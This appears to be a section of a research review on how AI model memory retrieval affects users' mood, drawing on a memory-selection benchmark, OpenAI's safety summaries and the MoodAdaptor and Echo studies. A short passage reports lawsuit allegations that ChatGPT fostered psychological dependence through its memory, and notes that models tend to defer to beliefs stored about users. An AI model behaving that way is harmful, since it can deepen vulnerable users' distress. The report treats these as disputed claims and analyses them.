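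The researchers then had DeepSeek-V3 write replies using memories retrieved by different methods. GPT-4o rated all the replies for empathy, and people rated some of them.

| How DeepSeek-V3 got the memory | Empathy (GPT-4o) | Empathy (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search of all memories, best model | 4.38 | – |
| MemOS, a complete memory system | 4.48 | – |
| Its own choice among memories on the same topic | 4.59 | 4.23 |
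| The same choice with step-by-step reasoning | 4.66 | 4.42 |
| The intended memory, supplied directly | 4.91 | 4.63 |

People also rated three other language models 0.46 to 0.65 points higher when the models had the intended memory. When the models themselves chose from memories on the right topic, only about half of their choices were of the right type. With lonely users, they tended to choose memories of achievements when the mapping specified memories of relationships.

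For example, in one dialogue a photographer feels that nobody understands his work after an audience dismisses its environmental theme. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned step by step, it encouraged him by recalling a little girl at his exhibition who had asked her mother to use fewer plastic bags. When it was given the intended memory, about a professor who admires his approach, it encouraged him to talk to the professor.

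The reply about the girl would count as a retrieval error, though many people might like it just as well. GPT-4o wrote each conversation around the intended memory, which accounts for some of the rise in empathy. It also means that other comforting memories of the same type count as wrong. Two annotators checked a sample of the dialogues and judged about a fifth of the responses inappropriate. The designers say that the mapping comes from theory and expert opinion and that nobody has shown it to be the best one. A memory's type doesn't determine its tone, because a relationship memory can be about a quarrel and a power memory can be about a weakness.

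The low recall is still good evidence that similarity search often misses the memory a conversation was written around. Shi's *Madeleine* found the same for memories that were relevant but unmentioned. But a benchmark with invented users can't show whether real users feel better when an assistant recalls the "right" type of memory.

### Allegations that memory made crises worse

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint, Raine v. OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged psychological dependence, partly through its persistent memory of intimate details. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Further lawsuits in November 2025 made similar allegations about memory.

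These are claims by one side in a dispute. The plaintiffs also blame other features, such as replies that agree too readily, so their complaints can't isolate the effect of memory. In the Raine case, nearly all the conversations took place before April 10, 2025, when OpenAI extended memory to all past chats. The allegation therefore mainly concerns the older list of saved memories, which a better-balanced search of past conversations would not have changed. The broader worry is still plausible, because PersistBench found that models often defer to beliefs stored about the user. They could also defer to a stored belief such as "nothing will ever improve".

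### What ChatGPT keeps about past distress

Forgetting all past distress would also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) notes that a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. To connect these signs across separate chats, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier context that matters for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them.

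OpenAI says ChatGPT uses the summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and that they are not part of its general personalisation or long-term memory. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should use it. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

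OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, for the tests across several conversations.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The figures describe how much more often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI doesn't report the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The company designed the tests to be difficult and ran them itself. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat someone as a risk when they aren't. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no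 meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

Other measures involve people outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a trusted person, whom the company may notify after automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern. OpenAI began introducing it on May 7, 2026. The company says parents who use parental controls also receive safety notifications about their teenagers.

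### Whether balancing could hide a decline

Balancing memories by tone can hide a decline in how a user is doing. Suppose 10% of a user's messages were negative in January and 60% are negative in June, and in both months she writes, "I'm useless at this job." A tone quota gives the model one negative memory out of three in both months, so the prompt doesn't show that her life has become harder. Calibrating to her whole history does little better, because the share of negative messages in a long history changes slowly.

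Top-k retrieval can also hide a change in how the user is doing. It may return three negative memories in January and three in June, because even a good month contains enough setbacks to fill a short list. The user then looks unwell in both months, which may make the assistant more cautious, but the results can't show that anything has changed. Three memories are too few to reveal a trend, however the system selects them.

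To detect a decline in a user's mood, a system has to count negative messages over time. It could compare their share in the past month with their share in the year before, for example 12 of 20 (60%) against 30 of 150 (20%). Because the calculation would use every message, it would not depend on which memories the search returned. The result could go into the prompt as a single line, next to a balanced selection of memories.

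Tone is a poor guide to danger, though. A person may write bitterly for weeks after a breakup without being at risk. Someone who calmly mentions giving away their belongings may be in serious danger, but a tone classifier would probably label the remark neutral. Detecting risk requires a model designed for that purpose, with access to the user's original words in the full record. If it received only balanced memories or neutral restatements, it would lack the same information as the model writing the reply.

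OpenAI's safety summaries are close to such a separate channel, since the company keeps them apart from general memory. In a system built this way, a warning about suicide would not compete with a memory of a praised presentation for one of three places. This largely answers the objection for acute danger, if the channel works as well in practice as in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI's temporary notes on serious safety concerns don't cover slower declines. Months of poor sleep, cancelled plans and growing self-doubt may never meet OpenAI's definition of a serious safety concern, and a note may expire before the pattern is clear. Keeping notes for longer would catch more of these cases, but people who have recovered would continue to get cautious replies after their crisis is over.

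## A field experiment with memories that match or oppose mood

One reason to balance an assistant's memory is that recalling a memory that opposes their mood might help a distressed person. *Technology and Reflection* (Konrad, Tucker and colleagues, 2016) tested this in daily life with MoodAdaptor, a web application that asked people how they felt and then showed them a memory they had written earlier. Happy memories improved bad moods and unhappy memories dampened good ones, but neither changed people's overall well-being after a month.

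Laboratory studies suggest that recalling happy memories improves mood less in people who have been depressed, and may make people who are currently depressed feel worse. None of these experiments involved a chat assistant, so applying their results to one takes some guesswork.

### How mood shapes what people remember

People tend to recall memories that match their mood. Faul and LaBar (2023), in *Mood-congruent memory revisited*, link this tendency, called mood-congruent memory, to the negative memory patterns that contribute to depression. Its best-known explanation is Gordon Bower's network theory, which also inspired Emotional RAG. In this theory, memory is a network in which each emotion is a node connected to the events that involved it. Konrad's (2016) dissertation on the MoodAdaptor experiment, *Does Mood Moderate the Relationship between Reflection and Well-being?*, gives the example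 of a frightening encounter with a snake, which connects the fear node to what the person remembers about the snake. When something else frightens the person later, activation spreads from the fear node and makes the snake easier to recall.

Experiments support the basic effect. *Output order effects in autobiographical memory in old age* describes one by Miranda and Kihlstrom in which people in a good mood recalled more positive events from their lives than people in a bad mood. Konrad notes that the effect is more reliable for good moods than for bad ones.

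Critics of Bower's theory say it ignores people's efforts to manage their moods. *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency* describes experiments by Parrott and Sabini in which sad people recalled happier memories than happy people did. Similarity search has no mechanism for offsetting a user's mood in this way.

A later version of the theory, Forgas's affect infusion model, predicts that mood matters most when people have to produce a response themselves, as when they recall events without cues. An assistant retrieves memories for the user, so it could in principle avoid this bias, as long as its search doesn't reproduce it.

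Depression strengthens the bias. A meta-analysis cited in *Cognitive Behavioral Performance of Untreated Depressed Patients with Mild Depressive Symptoms* found that depressed patients remember more negative material and less positive material than healthy people. But Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2010) report from earlier studies that when researchers explicitly ask for happy memories, depressed people recall ones just as positive as other people's, as rated by both the participants and independent judges. The two groups differ in how much these memories help them.

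### How MoodAdaptor worked

Konrad and colleagues recruited 131 people, of whom 128 finished the study. The average age was 25, and 91 were women. On the first day, each participant wrote about 15 good and 15 bad experiences from the past year and rated each from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). The researchers asked for recent, emotional events that still felt unresolved. To keep the ratings consistent, participants matched every number on the scale to an experience of their own.

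For the next 30 days, participants received a text message at three random times each day asking them to rate how they felt at that moment on the same scale. They answered 87 of the 90 messages on average, which produced 11,157 mood ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the application. Each version responded to either good or bad moods and showed either positive or negative memories. When a participant reported the mood their version responded to, the application sometimes showed one of their memories with its original rating. The participant wrote two or three sentences about how they now felt about the event, rated it again, and then rated their mood again. The application never showed the same memory twice.

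| Mood before | Memory shown | People in group | Reflections per person | Average change in mood | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (1–4) | Positive | 30 | 6.17 | +0.75 | 1.15 |
| Bad (1–4) | Negative | 34 | 6.97 | +0.10 | 0.23 |
| Good (6–9) | Positive | 30 | 11.87 | +0.04 | 0.14 |
| Good (6–9) | Negative | 34 | 12.62 | −0.53 | 1.01 |

The effect size d is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. The paper reports the two large values. The two small values are calculated from its averages and standard deviations, and the changes they measure were not statistically significant.

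The researchers compared how the same kind of memory affected people in different moods. Positive memories raised mood by 0.71 points more when people had been feeling bad than when they had been feeling good. The paper gives no effect size for this difference, but its figures imply a d of about 1.4. Negative memories lowered mood by 0.63 points more when people had been feeling good than when they had been feeling bad. The paper reports a d of 0.89 for this difference, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 1.3.

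The designer of an assistant can control which memory it retrieves but not the user's mood, and so needs to compare positive and negative memories within each mood. For people in a bad mood, a positive memory led to a mood 0.65 points better than a negative memory did (d of about 1.2). For people in a good mood, the difference was 0.57 points (d of about 1.3).

Neither comparison shows how much a happy memory improves mood relative to seeing no memory. People who report an unusually bad mood often feel a little better soon afterwards anyway. Those who saw an unhappy memory had the same chance to recover and gained only 0.10 points, but the memory may have limited their improvement. A group that rated its mood twice without seeing a memory would have provided this baseline.

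The improvement was also modest in everyday terms. One participant who was stressed at work said their mood rose from about a three to a four, which is still a bad mood on this scale.

### Why well-being may not have changed

Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the month on happiness, satisfaction with life and psychological well-being, which includes purpose and relationships. Scores did not change significantly over time or differ significantly between the groups. Among people who saw positive memories in bad moods, happiness rose from 73.1 to 74.6 on a 100-point scale and satisfaction with life from 68.3 to 70.9, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

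Konrad's dissertation reports that rumination, the habit of dwelling passively on one's negative feelings, did not change either. All 128 participants repeated the questionnaires three months later, and there was still no effect.

Six short reminders in a month were unlikely to change how satisfied someone was with their life, and Konrad and colleagues give the small number of reflections as one likely reason for the result. They also suggest that writing 30 memories on the first day may have given people some of the insight that reflection was supposed to bring. With groups of 30 or 34 people, the study could also have missed a small benefit or harm. An assistant that people use every day might bring up many more memories, so the result doesn't rule out a cumulative effect in either direction.

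### Competition between mood and memory

Konrad and colleagues explain their results as a competition between mood and memory. When a good mood outweighs a bad memory, the person comes to accept the event or feels more distant from it. When a bad mood outweighs a good memory, the person starts to see the event's flaws, which psychologists call kill-joy thinking.

The evidence comes from software that counted types of words in what people wrote. Negative emotion words made up 1.90% of reflections on positive memories when people were in a bad mood and 1.16% when they were in a good mood (d = 0.66). One participant had been excited that people wanted to try her new coaching service. When she saw this memory in a bad mood, she wrote that she felt "a little like so what?" and doubted her abilities.

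When writing about negative memories, people in a good mood used more words of acceptance, such as "ok" and "agree" (0.19% vs. 0.07%, d = 0.50). They also used more third-person pronouns such as "they" and "their" (0.73% vs. 0.30%, d = 0.74), which the researchers read as a sign of distance. A student who had once been upset about a D on an economics test wrote that it had all turned out okay.

These differences are small in practice. The gap in negative words is about one extra negative word per 135 words, or perhaps one in every three or four reflections. The prompt also asked about people's current feelings, so some of the negative words may describe the bad mood rather than the memory. Comparing how people re-rated the same kind of memory in the two moods would test the explanation more directly, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

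If the explanation is right, a happy memory can lift someone's mood while losing some of its own appeal. In the group that saw positive memories in bad moods, people who wrote more in the past tense also tended to decline in psychological well-being (r = −0.45). Konrad and colleagues suggest asking people how a memory applies to their present or future, though a correlation among 29 people is weak support for this advice. An assistant could do this by asking what made the April presentation go well and whether the user could do it again.

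### Writing down good events and seeing them again

An earlier study of Echo, a smartphone application, found the lasting benefit that the MoodAdaptor study did not. In that 2013 study, by Isaacs and colleagues, 44 people recorded about three experiences a day for a month and later wrote about them again. They produced more than 12,000 recordings and reflections, and their well-being improved. They averaged 53 reflections each, compared with 9 in the MoodAdaptor study.

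*What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (Hollis, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) examined which part of this helped in a later trial that randomly assigned 105 people to four versions of Echo for 28 days. Two versions accepted only positive entries, rated 5 or higher, and two accepted only negative entries, rated 4 or lower. Participants made at least two entries a day. In one positive and one negative version, they also saw entries again after one to three weeks and wrote about how they now felt.

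People who recorded positive events improved in psychological well-being compared with those who recorded negative ones (partial η² = 0.08, meaning the difference accounted for about 8% of the variation not due to other factors). Their rumination also fell by comparison (partial η² = 0.04), but happiness did not differ significantly between the groups. Seeing the entries again added no measurable benefit.

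So the benefit seems to have come from noticing good events and writing them down, which a memory search doesn't involve. Retrieving the praised presentation may improve a conversation without having the same effect as spending a month looking for things that went well. But all four groups recorded events, so the results could reflect a benefit from positive entries, harm from negative ones, or both.

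The intensity of the negative entries also mattered. Happiness fell among people whose entries had an average rating of 3 or lower, but rose among those who recorded milder negative events. Hollis and colleagues found no differences between the very negative group and the other participants at the start, but participants chose what to record, so that group may simply have had a worse month. This result is a reason to be careful with systems that favour a user's most intense memories.

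In MoodAdaptor, unhappy memories left bad moods roughly unchanged. *Deliberately Retrieved Negative Memories Can Improve Mood* proposes that an unhappy memory can help because a person may see that things are better now. A memory of a failed presentation might reassure someone who has since recovered from it, though it probably wouldn't help someone who has just failed again.

### Happy memories in people with depression

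Many laboratory studies first make people sad, often with a film clip, and then ask them to recall events from their own lives. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, a systematic review, describes one in which participants wrote down five memories from their school years. Those whose memories were more positive recovered better from the sad film. In another experiment, how much a happy memory helped depended heavily on how vividly people pictured it.

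The results are different for people with a history of depression. *Remembrance of happy things past* summarises studies by Joormann and colleagues:

| Participants | Effect of recalling happy memories on a sad mood |
|---|---|
| Never depressed | Improved |
| Depressed in the past | No change |
| Currently depressed | Became worse |

Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema add that for depressed people, distraction repaired a sad mood better than happy memories did. In *Cognition and Depression*, Gotlib and Joormann (2010) list three mechanisms that link biased thinking to depression. One is the inability to use positive material to manage a bad mood.

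Joormann and colleagues think that a happy memory sets off rumination in depressed people because they compare it with how they feel now, and the present looks worse. *Remembrance of happy things past* adds that depressed people find happy memories hard to retrieve, which may make them less rewarding. An assistant could retrieve the memory for them, but it couldn't prevent the comparison. A user who writes "I'm useless at this job" might take the praise from April as evidence of her ability, or as a sign of how far she has fallen since.

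MoodAdaptor can't show which reaction is more common, because the published analysis doesn't separate participants by depression. One participant with mild depression said hopeful memories lifted her mood the most, which suggests the laboratory findings don't apply to everyone.

This is a serious problem for using memories to cheer users up. The people who write the most distressed messages may include many of those whom happy memories help least, and an assistant usually doesn't know who has been depressed. A designer could give the model the memory of the praised presentation as relevant information and let it decide from the conversation whether to mention it.

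### What carries over to an assistant

MoodAdaptor participants knew they were taking part in a reflection exercise. They read a memory in their own words, wrote about it and rated it. An assistant may instead put the same memory in its prompt and never mention it. The user then gets a somewhat more encouraging reply but doesn't relive the event, so she can't enjoy the memory or find fault with it. Designers therefore can't learn much about this hidden use from the 0.75-point gain or the kill-joy effect.

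When an assistant does mention a memory, its use is closer to the experiment. But a short reminder in a chat may be less vivid than two or three sentences of the user's own writing. *Tell me all about it* found that people felt less emotion when they told a memory aloud than when they pictured it. In one of its experiments, recalling positive memories did not change people's mood. A user who came to complain may also find the reminder dismissive, whereas the participants had agreed to be prompted.

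The memories were also selected differently. MoodAdaptor chose them by rating alone, from a pool with equal numbers of good and bad ones, so a participant who was stressed at work might see a memory about a friend. A balanced search of an assistant's memory would more often return a memory on the same subject as the message, such as the April presentation. That memory counters the complaint more directly, but it also makes a direct comparison with the failure more likely. A system that selects by need might choose the memory about the friend instead.

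MoodAdaptor also used people's own ratings of their mood, while an assistant has to infer mood from the text and may mistake a joke or a blunt style for distress.

When participants saw their memories again, the average rating of negative memories rose from 2.45 to 3.44, while that of positive memories fell only from 7.45 to 7.00. Psychologists have often found that bad feelings about an event fade faster than good ones. This matters for any store of old text, because a message from the day of a failure still expresses the feeling at its original strength. A model that reads it months later may respond as if the event still hurts as much as it did then. Showing the date gives the model evidence that the feeling may have faded.

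### The cost for people who feel well

Opposing a good mood lowered it by 0.53 points, and people are in good moods far more often than bad ones. In a pilot study with 30 students, 60% of the mood ratings were positive, 13% negative and 27% neutral. If a system opposed every good and bad mood and had the effects measured in the main experiment, the average change per rating would be

0.13 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.53 ≈ −0.22

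On average, people would feel slightly worse. If the system opposed only bad moods, the average change would be about +0.10. A balanced list would probably have a weaker effect than either figure suggests, because it mixes tones rather than only opposing the user's mood. But the direction of the harm is clear enough. A user who writes "The presentation went really well!" gains little from a reminder of March, and a tone quota applied to every message would reserve a place for one.

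A designer could therefore apply the correction only to distressed messages. The system would then soften bad moods without changing good ones, so the memories a user sees over a year would be more positive than their history as a whole. Whether that is acceptable depends on the target proportions, which can't be determined from the experiment.

Some people in a good mood need to hear about a past failure. A user who is excited about leaving her job to start a business should probably hear that her last one failed because she ran out of savings, even if it dampens her mood. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which students recalled memories that opposed their mood before a class, to be more level-headed around their peers. In such cases, the unhappy memory is worth retrieving because it bears on what the person is about to do, and a search for relevant entries could find it without a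 rule about tone.
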